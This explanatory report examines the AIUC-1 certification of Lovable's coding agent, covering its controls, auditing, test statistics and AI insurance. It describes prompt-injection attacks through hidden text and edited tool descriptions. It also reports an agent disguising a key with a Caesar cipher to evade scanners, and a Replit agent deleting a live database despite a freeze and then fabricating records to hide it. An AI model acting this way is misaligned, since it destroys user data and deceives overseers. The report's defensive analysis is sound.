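The third measure also helps against prompt injection. If a database password is in the text the model reads, an attacker can use hidden instructions to tell the agent to repeat it. An agent that never sees the password cannot reveal it, although an attacker might still trick the agent into using the database connection.

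For the first measure AIUC suggests two ways of detecting secrets. Pattern matching looks for known formats, such as the fixed letters with which many companies begin their keys. Entropy-based detection looks for strings that seem random. If each different character *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of a string, its entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A string of eight identical letters scores 0 bits per character, and a string of 16 different characters scores 4. Long machine-generated keys score high. A short password that a person made up can look like ordinary text, so both methods may miss it.

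The choice of method would have mattered for the OpenAI key that an agent disguised with a Caesar cipher. A pattern scanner would probably miss the key, because shifting the letters changes its familiar opening. The entropy stays the same, because each letter appears as often as the one it replaced. But AIUC suggests entropy checks only for user input. For the agent's finished files it suggests scanning for "common credential patterns", and a vendor that followed the example literally could miss the disguised key.

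In A008, removing secrets from stored conversations is only a "may". It is arguably one of the most important A008 measures for Lovable, whose April 2026 incident exposed users' chat histories, including any passwords in them. A vendor could meet the first "should" by warning a user who pastes in a password, and still keep the password in the chat.

### Secure patterns: B010

B010 requires safeguards that "promote secure patterns and prevent known vulnerabilities in generated code". Its first "should" item covers common web flaws. AIUC's examples include the standard defences against SQL injection (database queries that keep a visitor's text separate from the commands) and cross-site scripting (pages that display a visitor's text without running it as a script). In Veracode's tests, models already handled SQL injection well but cross-site scripting very badly, so the control could make more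 difference to the latter.

The second "should" covers sign-in and permissions. The agent should use established sign-in code, avoid inventing its own encryption, and add access checks by default. This part of B010 is the most relevant to Lovable's record. Someone who asks for a booking site rarely thinks to specify that patients must not see each other's bookings, and default access checks protect those patients anyway.

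The third, B010.3, covers software packages. The optional measures include making session cookies safer, checking user input, and keeping personal data out of an app's logs. AIUC does not mention log injection, the flaw that models handled worst in Veracode's tests, though checking user input would help prevent it.

How much B010 achieves depends largely on what counts as "promoting" a secure pattern. A vendor could tell the agent in its standing prompt to write secure code. That is a real safeguard, but Wu and colleagues found that the effect of their one-sentence reminder varied enormously between models. Two vendors could therefore adopt the same measure and get very different results. Only testing the code would reveal the difference, and B010 sets no maximum rate of insecure code.

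### Sandboxes and outside connections: B006.3 and E009

B006 is about agents that exceed their authority. Under its two "shoulds", a vendor restricts the agent to approved services and tools, and monitors it for attempts to go further. B006.3 is the "may" that adds protection while the agent is working. AIUC gives four examples:

- running the agent's code in a sandbox with limits on the files, network connections and credentials it can reach;
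- watching for changes to the descriptions of outside tools after the vendor has approved them;
- checking each action against a policy before it happens;
- scanning the agent's configuration files for hidden instructions.

The last example addresses the attack that Pillar Security demonstrated, and the second addresses a less obvious version of it. An agent reads a tool's description to learn how to use the tool, so an attacker who edits the description after approval can slip the agent new instructions.

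A sandbox can stop an attack even if the agent doesn't recognise it. Suppose hidden text causes the agent to try to copy a customer table to a stranger's server. If the sandbox blocks connections to unknown addresses, the copy fails. But a coding agent needs some connections to do its job, for example to install packages or update a database, and an attacker can misuse any connection the vendor leaves open.

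E009 covers access by third parties. CompliancePoint's earlier list had only a short instruction to monitor such access. Under the July version, the vendor logs connections to outside services, user sessions and data exchanges, including who connected, when, from where and what they opened. Investigators can use these logs to work out what an intruder took. Alerts about unusual activity, which could help stop an intruder in time, are optional.

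### Lovable's stated safeguards

AIUC wrote the white paper with Lovable. It sorts 75 risks into 13 categories and groups the categories into seven priority domains. The outside contributors worked on the standard itself. Moras says more than 100 security and risk leaders from Fortune 500 companies also contributed to the standard.

In July, Lovable referred readers to the white paper for how it meets each requirement and how its platform performed. The May edition announced the audit before it happened, so it could not have included the results. Lovable must have either updated the paper since then or been referring to earlier tests.

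Lovable's July roundup, published two days after the certification notice, describes several safeguards that correspond to requirements in AIUC-1. The pairings below are an interpretation, because the roundup does not link features to individual requirements.

| Risk | Closest requirement | What Lovable describes |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | B010 | A quick scan before every publication and a full code review on request |
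| Leaked secrets | A008 | Checks for exposed secrets and an overview for administrators |
| Unsafe packages | B010.3 | An overview of supply-chain security |
| Customers seeing each other's projects | A005 | Separate permissions for an app and the project behind it |
| An agent exceeding its authority | B006 | No sandbox or limit on the agent's tools |

The quick check, called Basic Scan, takes 10 to 15 seconds. It examines the project's settings, database structure, row-level security policies and any exposed sensitive data, then returns a pass, a warning or a "critical" result. Lovable calls it a safety net and not a full audit. The company does not say whether a critical result stops the user from publishing. This omission is important because Lovable defended its exposed teaching app in February by saying that users must act on scan results.

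Deep Scan uses AI to review the whole codebase in two to four minutes. It looks for access rules that are too permissive, server functions that anyone can call, exposed secrets, and unsafe handling of user input. It should therefore catch a database policy whose condition is `true`, which Palmer said the 2025 scanner would pass. But a builder has to start Deep Scan manually unless an administrator on an enterprise plan has scheduled it. A user with no technical background may reasonably assume that passing Basic Scan means there is nothing more to check.

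The user must also interpret Deep Scan's findings. Deng and colleagues checked their AI auditors' findings against the live sites, which most Lovable users could not do.

Both scans run after the agent has written the code, while most of AIUC's examples under B010 are about getting the agent to write safe code. A good scanner can catch vulnerabilities the agent introduces, but somebody then has to fix them. If the user asks the agent to fix them, the fixes need checking too, since agents sometimes clear an error by weakening a protection.

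Lovable also says that publishing an app never exposes its source code or chat history, and that administrators can limit who may publish outside the company. These controls would help with the accidental exposures that Red Access reported in May, but might not have prevented the April incident, which was Lovable's own mistake. The requirement closest to that failure is A005, on keeping customers' data separate, which was in the standard before July.

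### From text to proof: B010.3

Under B010.3, a vendor should have safeguards against "dependency risks in generated code", where a dependency is a package that an app needs to run. AIUC gives three examples: avoiding open-ended version numbers, checking that packages exist before adding them, and steering the agent away from packages that are abandoned or have names imitating popular ones. AIUC joins the examples with "or", so a vendor need not do all three.

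Suppose the physiotherapist with the booking site asks for a better calendar. The agent adds two packages to the project's manifest, the file that lists its dependencies:

```
"dependencies": {
  "react": "*",
  "clinic-slot-picker": "1.0.0"
}
```

React is a real and very popular package. The asterisk lets the installer use any version, usually the newest, so if an attacker gained control of React and published a harmful update, the app could install it automatically. In this example, the model made up the second package, and nobody has registered the name.

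AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board includes a worked example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. It covers, in order, the risk, the settings that limit the agent, the records of its actions, an outside test, and a record of what the testers found and whether the vendor fixed it. The same approach would work for packages. The illustration below does not describe the evidence Lovable gave its auditor.

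The policy would be a short written rule that the agent may add only packages that exist in the public registry and must specify an exact version for each. It would also name the person who can approve exceptions.

The technical measure would be a program between the agent and the installer that looks up each package name, rejects any that don't exist, and replaces open-ended version numbers with exact ones. This is a stronger safeguard than an instruction in the agent's prompt, which the model might not follow.

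The log would let an auditor confirm that the program really runs:

```
14:02:11  react               *      found      changed to 19.1.0
14:02:11  clinic-slot-picker  1.0.0  not found  blocked
```

An outside tester could send the agent several hundred requests that have previously led models to invent packages. The tester would then inspect the manifests and installation records, since an agent can describe a package correctly in the chat and still install something else. The vendor would pass if no invented package got through. A useful report would also give the number of requests, the model version and the results of any retest.

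The platform could still install malware even if all this evidence is sound. Suppose that a week after the test, an attacker registers `clinic-slot-picker` and uploads a malicious version 1.0.0. The next time the agent suggests the package, the program finds it in the registry, checks that the version number is exact, allows the installation and logs a success. Fixing the version doesn't help in this case, because it gives every customer the same malicious release.

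Spracklen and colleagues had already pointed out this weakness in registry checks. AIUC's third example helps only if somebody has identified the package as a fake. A vendor could also reject packages with few downloads, but Lanyado's harmless test package showed that an invented name can attract many downloads. Another option, which AIUC does not list, is to refuse very new packages. That would at least give the registry time to find and remove malicious ones, but it would also block some legitimate software.

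The optional sandbox in B006.3 could limit the damage during installation by keeping the malicious code away from the database and the open internet. It would not help once the physiotherapist published the app, because the package would then be part of the live site and could read whatever the rest of the site's code can read, including the patients' bookings.

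## How is a platform tested and audited, and what does a pass show?

To assess an applicant for AIUC-1, AIUC attacks the company's agent to see how it behaves, and an accredited auditor checks the company's policies, code and records. AIUC then issues the certificate. Lovable passed both parts, but its July announcements contain very little about how its agent performed under attack.

### From scoping to certificate

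Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, says in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that the process takes most organisations four to eight weeks. To illustrate the steps, this section follows an imaginary company that runs a coding agent and wants a certificate for it.

The company first decides which agent the certificate will cover, and with which tools and data. Schellman suggests that a company with several agents start with the riskiest, such as the one that makes the most decisions alone or has access to the most sensitive data. This scope also determines which requirements apply. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide for the voice agent company ElevenLabs, counts 130 controls in the standard, 65 mandatory and 65 optional. Some controls apply only to agents that generate code, and others only to agents that speak.

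AIUC staff then compare the company's policies, technical documents, safeguards and test procedures with the standard. They might find, for example, that nobody has to approve a switch to a new AI model, and that the agent sometimes copies a user's password into the code it writes.

AIUC staff also help close these gaps. They might help the company draft an approval rule and plan a filter that keeps passwords out of finished files. AIUC later tests the agent with that filter in place, so it is partly judging work it helped with.

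Schellman says it acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant, which keeps its conclusions free of conflicts of interest. But when it announced its partnership with AIUC in February, Schellman (2026) listed "certification guidance" among the services it would provide. This may only mean explaining the process. *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, from another audit firm, Sensiba, offers applicants a "roadmap for the audit process" and help in identifying gaps. Audit firms evidently differ on where checking ends and advising begins.

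Once the company has closed its gaps, AIUC tests the agent by running thousands of scenarios, modelled on real incidents, against the live version that customers use. A tester might paste a database password into the chat and ask for a feature that needs it, or hide an instruction in a file the agent has to read. If the tests expose weaknesses, the company fixes them before the final audit.

The auditor has to establish that the safeguards exist and that the company uses them. AIUC-1 requires auditors to review production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba. At the imaginary company, the auditor would read the new approval rule and ask who approved the latest model. The auditor would also check the live code for the password filter and the logs for files it had blocked.

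The auditor's report goes to AIUC, which reviews it and issues the certificate. The company also gets a badge for its website and a full report with the test results. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that sells AI customer-service agents, advises buyers to ask for the full report rather than rely on the badge.

### Who does what

Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate. But AIUC wrote in its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board in July, that auditors assess the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the material. The auditor's findings presumably carry great weight in AIUC's decision.

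| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write and revise the standard | AIUC |
| Accredit auditors | AIUC |
| Choose the auditor | The applicant |
| Find gaps and help to fix them | AIUC, in some cases with the auditor |
| Attack the agent | AIUC |
| Review the evidence and write the audit report | The auditor |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC |

The auditor's role can be narrow. BSI, the British standards and certification body, offers only an "Operational Controls Audit" in its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The audit covers governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

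In its announcement, Lovable described the certification as "independently verified" and backed by "quarterly third-party red-teaming". Under AIUC's current model, AIUC is the third party that does the red-teaming. It is independent of Lovable, but it also wrote the standard and issued the certificate. Only the auditor is separate from both companies.

Lovable did not name the auditor in any of its three July announcements. Schellman is an obvious candidate because it was the first firm AIUC accredited and it audited Cursor, but this is a guess, since AIUC has accredited other firms.

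### Twelve months and a test every quarter

A certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC retests the agent at least every three months, and the auditor repeats the full audit once a year. If Lovable's certificate dates from 22 July 2026, its retests are due around 22 October, 22 January and 22 April, and the certificate expires in July 2027.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The quarterly tests and the annual audit also catch different problems. Suppose the imaginary company stops following its approval rule a month after the audit. The next quarterly test would reveal this only if the agent behaved worse as a result. Otherwise, the auditor might not find out until the next annual audit, eleven months later.

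It is unclear how badly an agent can do in a retest and still keep its certificate. Fin says the certificate stays valid only with testing every three months, but gives no pass mark. AIUC-1 requires a vendor to have its agent tested but sets no maximum failure rate. For adversarial tests, the standard also calls for the vendor to name someone responsible for each fix and set deadlines by severity. This suggests that a vendor whose agent does poorly normally draws up a repair plan and keeps its certificate in the meantime. A buyer could ask Lovable whether any retest led to such a plan and whether the repairs are complete.

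### What is public about Lovable's results

Lovable announced that it had passed. In its July roundup, it described the tests as "comprehensive adversarial testing" for risks including insecure code, leaked secrets and hallucinations. It referred readers to its white paper for details of how the platform performed.

None of the three July announcements gives the number of tests or failures, the models the agent used, or the test dates.

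ElevenLabs disclosed more about its testing than Lovable did. Limebear reports that ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 technical tests across 14 risk categories. We can't assume a similar number for Lovable, because AIUC chooses tests to suit what an agent can do, and a voice agent has different weaknesses from an agent that edits databases. Schellman's general description makes it likely that Lovable's agent also faced thousands of scenarios, but the evidence doesn't support a more specific claim.

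Even the ElevenLabs figure counts tests, not failures. According to Limebear, the process produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk. Lovable's audit report should therefore include these rates, and a buyer who signs a confidentiality agreement may be able to see them.

### What 5,000 clean tests would prove

Suppose an agent passes all 5,000 of its tests (a hypothetical figure, not Lovable's result). Its true failure rate could be zero, or it could be low enough that no failure happened to occur in 5,000 tests.

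Call the true failure rate *p*, and assume that it is the same in every test and that the tests are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on another. The chance that an agent passes all *n* tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* were high, a clean run would be very unlikely. The usual way to set an upper limit is to find the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

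(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. For 5,000 tests, the 95% upper bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of a clean run would have been less than 5%.

Lovable says its users start 1.2 million projects a week. If each project were one session, an agent with a failure rate at the 0.06% bound would fail in about 720 projects a week. A failure might be an odd answer or a published password, so severity matters as well as the number.

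The bound for any one risk is much weaker because testers have to divide their tests among many risks. If they spread 5,000 tests evenly over the 75 risks that Gustafsson says Lovable's review covered, each risk would get about 67.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures still possible in a million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 4.4% | 44,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 60 |

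The million sessions in the first row are all ones where that risk arises. An agent could pass all 67 tests for leaked passwords and still leak a password in one of every 23 sessions where a user pastes one in. Buyers who care about a particular risk should therefore ask how many tests covered it.

They also need the number of failures. One failure in 5,000 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.06% to about 0.095%, and ten raise it to about 0.34%. Since AIUC publishes no pass mark, any of these results might count as a pass.

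### Why the agent may do worse in use

The arithmetic works only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Neither assumption is safe for a coding agent.

Testers often produce thousands of prompts by rewording a smaller number of attacks. Suppose the 5,000 tests consist of 100 attacks with 50 versions of each, and an agent that resists one version always resists the other 49. The tests then provide only 100 independent results, so the upper bound is about 3% instead of 0.06%. The bound for real rewordings would fall somewhere between these two figures, so a large test count is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the number of distinct attacks.

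Repairs cause a similar problem. The company fixes weaknesses that the tests expose, but if AIUC then repeats the same prompts, a clean result may show only that the company has blocked those prompts. Testers need new versions of the attacks to find out whether the underlying weakness is gone. *Response to Consultation* recommends that assurance reports record findings, repairs and retests, which would let a buyer check how repairs were tested.

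The tests are also not a random sample of what users do. AIUC bases its scenarios on known incidents and makes them hostile, so an ordinary user asking for a booking site may be far less likely to trigger a failure than a tester. But failures could also be more common in real use than in the tests. Suppose the agent never fails on the kinds of task the testers tried, but 1% of real sessions involve a kind they did not think of, and the agent fails in a tenth of those. It would fail 1,000 times in a million sessions, well above the supposed limit of 600.

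Attackers choose their inputs, which makes an average failure rate even less informative. Someone trying to steal a customer table needs only one successful attempt. If an agent's failure rate is exactly at the 0.06% bound, an attacker who makes 5,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker can do better by studying each refusal and adjusting the next attempt. Blocking an account after a few suspicious requests could reduce the danger more than slightly lowering the failure rate.

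The tests are still useful. When an agent fails a well-known attack, its maker can fix the weakness before an intruder finds it. A run with no failures is good evidence that the tested version resists the attacks AIUC tried. It is much weaker evidence about new attacks, and no statistical bound covers a version that AIUC has not tested.

### When the model changes between tests

Lovable changes its models often. Alexandre Pesant, who leads product at Lovable, told Anthropic that the company had adopted every update because each one improved on the last. Pesant also said that a main agent hands parts of a job to subagents, each running on whichever model suits the task. Lovable can therefore change part of the system while the product looks the same to its users.

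A safeguard that works with one model can fail with another, although a better model may well be safer. For instance, the one-sentence security reminder that Wu and colleagues tried helped some models far more than others. If Lovable switched models the day after a quarterly test, its customers could use the new combination of model and safeguards for almost three months before AIUC's next scheduled test.

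AIUC set out a stricter approach in its submission to the Financial Stability Board. It proposed defining a "material change" as one that could reasonably alter the risk of an AI system, the effectiveness of a control, the limits within which the system may operate or an earlier assurance conclusion. Its list of possible triggers includes changes to:

- the model, its version or its safety settings;
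- the standing instructions and guardrails;
- the tools, connected systems and ability to run code;
- the agent's credentials, permissions and autonomy.

A new incident or a drop in performance can also trigger a reassessment. AIUC suggested that if the user can show that a change affects only part of the system, reassessing that part is enough. For example, a new model for a subagent that writes database rules would call for new tests of access control but perhaps not of offensive language.

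This is a good answer to the problem, but AIUC wrote it as advice to financial institutions, not as a rule for certified vendors. AIUC-1's requirement E004 requires the vendor to decide which changes need formal review or approval, and C002 requires it to test those changes internally before release. An auditor can check that Lovable has a list of these changes and follows it. But if the list left out routine model updates, these two requirements would not make Lovable test them.

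A buyer can ask Lovable which model updates it has made since the last outside test and what it tested before each one. AIUC's proposed triggers are a useful checklist for this.

### Who sets the scope

Besides deciding what counts as an agent, the vendor chooses which agent to certify and which tools, data flows and setting the audit covers, as Zeltser points out. A company could certify a cautious version of its agent and sell customers one with more powerful tools. Zeltser advises buyers to distrust a certificate with a vague scope such as "the agent", because it probably won't cover what they use.

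Zeltser's criticism dates from May at the latest, and AIUC had a partial reply by July. In its submission, AIUC cites published guidance on scoping an audit and explains that the scope takes account of an agent's capabilities, architecture and deployment context. A company whose agent writes code therefore shouldn't be able to avoid the requirements for generated code by calling the agent a chatbot. The guidance limits the vendor's choice of requirements, but the vendor still chooses which product to submit.

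AIUC proposed two definitions to the Financial Stability Board. An "AI agent" is the software that pursues a goal and takes actions. An "agentic system" is everything the agent operates through, including models, instructions, memory, tools, permissions, human oversight and the environment. AIUC argued that testing only the underlying model cannot establish whether a particular deployment is properly controlled.

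If a bank uses Lovable, its administrators decide who may publish apps outside the bank, which services the agent can connect to and what data employees may give it. Lovable's certificate cannot cover those decisions. AIUC told the Board that a supplier's certification does not show that a customer has configured the product properly, and that the customer remains accountable.

However, both definitions are proposals for the Board's glossary and not part of AIUC-1. They show that AIUC understands Zeltser's objection, but an auditor working from the July requirements would not have to apply them.

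### Who chooses and checks the auditor

The applicant chooses its auditor, so audit firms compete for its business. Zeltser warns that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already damaged confidence in SOC 2, and that the same competition could make AIUC-1 auditors less thorough.

Speed is already a selling point for AIUC-1. In Schellman's announcement, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani said the partnership would make certification "faster and more efficient". Limebear reports that the Italian property site Immobiliare.it certified a voice agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time configuring the tests. ElevenLabs' platform already met many of the requirements, which could explain the speed, but a buyer cannot tell from an audit's length whether it was efficient or superficial.

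Because AIUC controls the technical tests, a vendor that picks a lenient auditor might get an easy review of its policies and logs but would still face AIUC's attacks. The weakness is that every certified agent depends on one organisation's choice of tests. If AIUC overlooked a type of attack, changing auditors would not help. AIUC itself warned the Financial Stability Board that reliance on a few assurance providers or methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence".

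The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outside assessors they select. It proposes an independent body to provide accreditation and funding. This would address Zeltser's concern, because assessors would have less reason to please the companies they assess.

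Zeltser also objects that AIUC accredits the auditors itself. National accreditation bodies approve the firms that certify companies under ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and the AICPA governs SOC 2. When Zeltser wrote, no comparable outside body oversaw AIUC-1, so it was a "standard" only on AIUC's own authority.

AIUC checks the audit firms it approves. It gave Sensiba provisional accreditation while a witness audit was under way, in which the accrediting body watches the firm carry out a real audit. Sensiba must complete that audit to AIUC's satisfaction to receive full accreditation. Watching an audit gives AIUC better evidence of competence than an application form would.

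Schellman, Sensiba and BSI are also accredited by outside bodies to certify companies under ISO 42001. They are experienced and have reputations to protect, but that accreditation does not cover their AIUC-1 work. In a November article about a White House agreement on AI, Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, raised the wider question "Who audits the AI auditors?" and disclosed that Schellman sells AI auditing services (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

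Outside supervision of AIUC-1 audits may be changing. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the accountants' institute partnered with AIUC on a certification in October. The partnership came three months after Lovable's announcement, so it cannot have provided supervision of Lovable's original audit.

### Does the certificate cover the apps?

The certificate covers Lovable's agent but not the apps that its users publish. AIUC-1 does have requirements for generated code, but they concern how the agent generally writes code. For example, a tester can ask the agent for a physiotherapy booking site and check whether patients can see each other's records. A good result suggests that the agent is more likely to write the next booking site safely, but nobody from AIUC has examined the site that a particular physiotherapist published. The physiotherapist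 may also have ignored a warning or asked for changes that removed a protection.

The property company Immobiliare.it built its agent on ElevenLabs' certified platform but still had to get the agent certified separately. According to Limebear, companies in that position start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. Someone who builds an AI agent with Lovable might be able to get it certified the same way. Most booking sites and internal dashboards are not AI agents, so their owners would need a different kind of security review.

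Lovable also distinguishes its security checks from certification. In August, Lovable (2026) introduced the trust center, an automatic security page for newly published public apps, and headed one part of the announcement "This is not a certification". Lovable's software fills in the page from what it observes in the app, and the app's owner cannot edit the page. It lists encrypted connections, software packages, database protection and other controls.

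This kind of page is useful because it describes the version of the app that visitors are using, but some of the checks are shallow. Lovable compares the app's packages with a public database of known vulnerabilities, which would not include a malicious package that nobody has reported. The page also shows whether row-level security is switched on for every observable table, and whether an authorisation review has finished. Lovable does not say whether the page shows what the review found. The physiotherapist's site could therefore show that row-level security is on and the review is finished, even if a policy of `true` lets every visitor read every patient's bookings.

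## What does the Lloyd's-backed insurance cover, and who is insured?

No public document shows that Lovable has bought insurance through AIUC, or gives a limit, price or list of exclusions for such a policy. The available evidence is AIUC's general offer, a policy that another AIUC customer has announced, and two competing products from firms that work with Lloyd's underwriters.

### A certificate and a policy are separate purchases

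The Next Web wrote that "certification and liability arrive together", but AIUC's founders describe two products. Orrick, a law firm that contributed to the standard, interviewed Kvist in *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025). Kvist said that AIUC puts a certificate and an insurance product between an agent company and its customers.

Kvist and Dattani discussed certification and insurance in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast whose host had invested in AIUC. Vendors pay for certification every year, and Kvist confirmed that the price is broadly five or six figures. Insurance normally has a separate yearly fee. Dattani added that some companies, such as a firm whose AI produces marketing material, may need the testing but not the insurance.

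A vendor first earns the certificate and can then buy a policy if its system qualifies, according to Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends start-ups to job seekers. Zeltser likewise wrote in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that certification "enables" the insurance.

The dates also suggest that certification does not automatically come with cover. Ada had its registry entry in July 2025. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, the first policy for an AI agent went to ElevenLabs, which announced it in February 2026. If that is right, Ada was certified more than six months before AIUC insured any AI agent.

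The Next Web's version may come from AIUC's launch publicity. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that AIUC offers liability coverage "for AI vendors and their customers", and Fortune (2025) also described policies that cover both. Both reports describe what a policy does once somebody has bought it. The Next Web may have had information that neither company has published, but it did not identify a policy or policyholder.

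### Who could make a claim

Suppose Lovable did buy a liability policy, and its agent wrote the faulty booking site that exposed a physiotherapist's patient records. Lovable would be the policyholder. The physiotherapist would seek compensation from Lovable, and the insurer would pay what Lovable legally owed, within the terms of the policy. The patients would probably claim first against the physiotherapist rather than Lovable.

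AIUC's phrase "and their customers" could also mean that the policy names customers as additional insured parties, which would give them their own rights under it. AIUC has not published policy wording that would show whether it does.

The difference could decide whether the physiotherapist gets any money. In the dispute over its 2025 database flaw, Lovable argued that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own app. If a court agreed, Lovable would owe the physiotherapist nothing. The insurer might pay Lovable's legal costs, but the physiotherapist would bear the loss.

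In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes expects that customers will often blame the developer, and that the developer will reply that the customer set the agent up badly or gave it too much access. With Lovable, this kind of dispute could be especially hard to settle because the agent sets up much of the app and the user may not understand the settings.

Some insurance policies make someone contractually responsible for the cost regardless of legal fault, but what an ordinary liability policy pays still depends on what the policyholder owes. The Next Web's argument that insurance "routes around" the question of legal fault is therefore true only of some policies.

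Dattani described an alternative on the podcast, called a parametric policy. The insurer and the buyer agree in advance on a measurable event and a payment, such as $1 million if the agent does something it was not supposed to do. If the event occurs, the insurer pays without waiting for a court case. ElevenLabs has not said that its policy works this way.

### Who pays the claims

The Next Web also wrote that the certifying body "underwrites the risk". AIUC underwrites in the sense that it assesses and prices the risk. Underwriting can also mean promising to pay for losses, which AIUC's partner insurers do.

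Dattani said AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers put up the capital, pay the claims, and pay AIUC an amount that depends on how profitable the policies are. Why You Should Join adds that this income comes mostly from commission on premiums, with a possible bonus if claims stay low enough.

AIUC therefore loses income if the agents it certifies cause large losses. Kvist pointed out that insurers would also stop working with AIUC, which would put it out of business. But payment of a customer's valid claim would not depend on AIUC's own money.

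Neither AIUC nor ElevenLabs has named the insurers. Dattani said only that they were among the most established in the world and had "been around for hundreds of years", which could describe Lloyd's or several old insurance companies. Staff from the insurers QBE and Generali helped AIUC write *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a long report on the market, but that does not show that either company backs AIUC's policies. The evidence for Lovable's connection to Lloyd's is The Next Web's article, which does not name a syndicate.

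### What AIUC offers to cover

AIUC's cover is affirmative, meaning that the policy states expressly that it pays for certain AI failures. Why You Should Join lists these:

- financial loss caused by hallucinations;
- leaks of data;
- infringement of intellectual property;
- harmful or defamatory outputs, and damage to a brand;
- faulty actions with tools, such as a wrong refund or purchase.

AIUC advertised coverage of up to $50 million, a figure that NBC News' *Insurance companies are trying to avoid big payouts by making AI safer* also gives. Both accounts date from 2025, before ElevenLabs announced its policy, so the figure is the most AIUC was offering, not an amount that a customer is known to have bought.

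Trout and colleagues cite what looks like one of these failures, a faulty tool action by a coding agent. An agent made by Replit, Lovable's competitor, deleted a live database after its user had told it to freeze all changes. It then made up about 4,000 records to hide what it had done.

It is less clear whether the insurance covers insecure code. Suppose the agent writes a database rule that lets every visitor read every patient's bookings, and a stranger copies them a month later. The data has leaked from an app that the physiotherapist published, and an insurer could reasonably argue that "data leakage" covers only leaks from the agent itself. Why You Should Join mentions unsafe code among the losses that AIUC could help with as agents take on more work, but doesn't list it among the failures covered now. This would be the most important point for a Lovable customer to check in the policy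 wording.

AIUC has not published its exclusions. The closest guide is its advice to other insurers, in which Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying AI model, including hallucinations, outages and defects that affect everyone who uses the model. Lovable builds its agent on other companies' models, so such an exclusion could remove much of the cover.

It also seems to conflict with AIUC's offer, which lists hallucinations first among the failures it covers. The two could be consistent if the policy paid for hallucinations that the vendor's own safeguards should have caught, but not for a fault in the model. Someone would then have to determine which of these caused a given loss. Trout and colleagues admit that this is often impossible without proper technical logs, and that a badly supported exclusion only moves the uncertainty from the policy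 to the claim.

Two companies with the same certificate could also have very different insurance. Why You Should Join reports that vendors with better audit results get better terms, while riskier ones have to fix problems before they can buy a policy. According to TBPN Digest, each vendor buys cover for the three to five risks that worry it most.

### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs is the best precedent because it announced that it had a policy in force. Its press release of 11 February 2026 described the company as the first to go live with AIUC-1-backed insurance for AI voice agents.

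Like Lovable, ElevenLabs has customers who build things on its platform. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the policy covers the actions of ElevenLabs' agents when customers deploy them. ElevenLabs' own example is an agent that gives a customer incorrect information. TBPN Digest adds data leaks and unauthorised advice as examples.

A similar policy for Lovable might cover what its agent does while building an app, but not necessarily the finished app. A voice agent causes most of its harm during a conversation, whereas a coding agent can leave a flaw that nobody notices for months. Whether a policy covers a flaw discovered that late depends on its wording, and no such wording is public.

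ElevenLabs did not disclose the insurer, the limit, the deductible or the exclusions. Its announcement also blurs the difference between certification and insurance. Mati Staniszewski, a co-founder, said that the certification gives partners the "AI insurance coverage they need". But other statements in the announcement describe an opportunity to buy insurance. The company wrote that agents "can now be insured", and Kvist said that insurers were "offering" cover to companies that earn the certificate.

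Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it collects the data it needs to price these risks, according to TBPN Digest. Early buyers may therefore get favourable prices, but the terms could change considerably when they renew.

### Why companies want separate AI insurance

Most businesses already have insurance that might pay for some AI failures. Cyber policies cover hacking and data breaches, professional and technology liability policies cover mistakes in a company's services, and general liability policies cover injuries and property damage. Many of these policies don't mention AI, which insurers call silent cover.

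The law firm Fenwick explains that insurers implicitly covered AI risks under such policies because they had not excluded those risks. A policy that doesn't mention AI can therefore help the policyholder, but it can also lead to a long dispute. Dattani compared the situation to the early 2000s, when insurers and their customers spent years in court over whether older policies covered computer failures. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) makes the same comparison and warns that a company may discover a gap in its coverage only when it makes a claim.

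Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026. Insurers had not priced this risk, and many did not know how much of it they had. The report cites one survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

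Insurers are now adding AI exclusions to policies that previously didn't mention AI. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced forms in January 2026 that let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Its definition of generative AI includes systems that create code, which would include Lovable's agent. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed exclusions. US regulators had approved more than 80% of such forms by the time Trout and colleagues wrote. Ross (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI.

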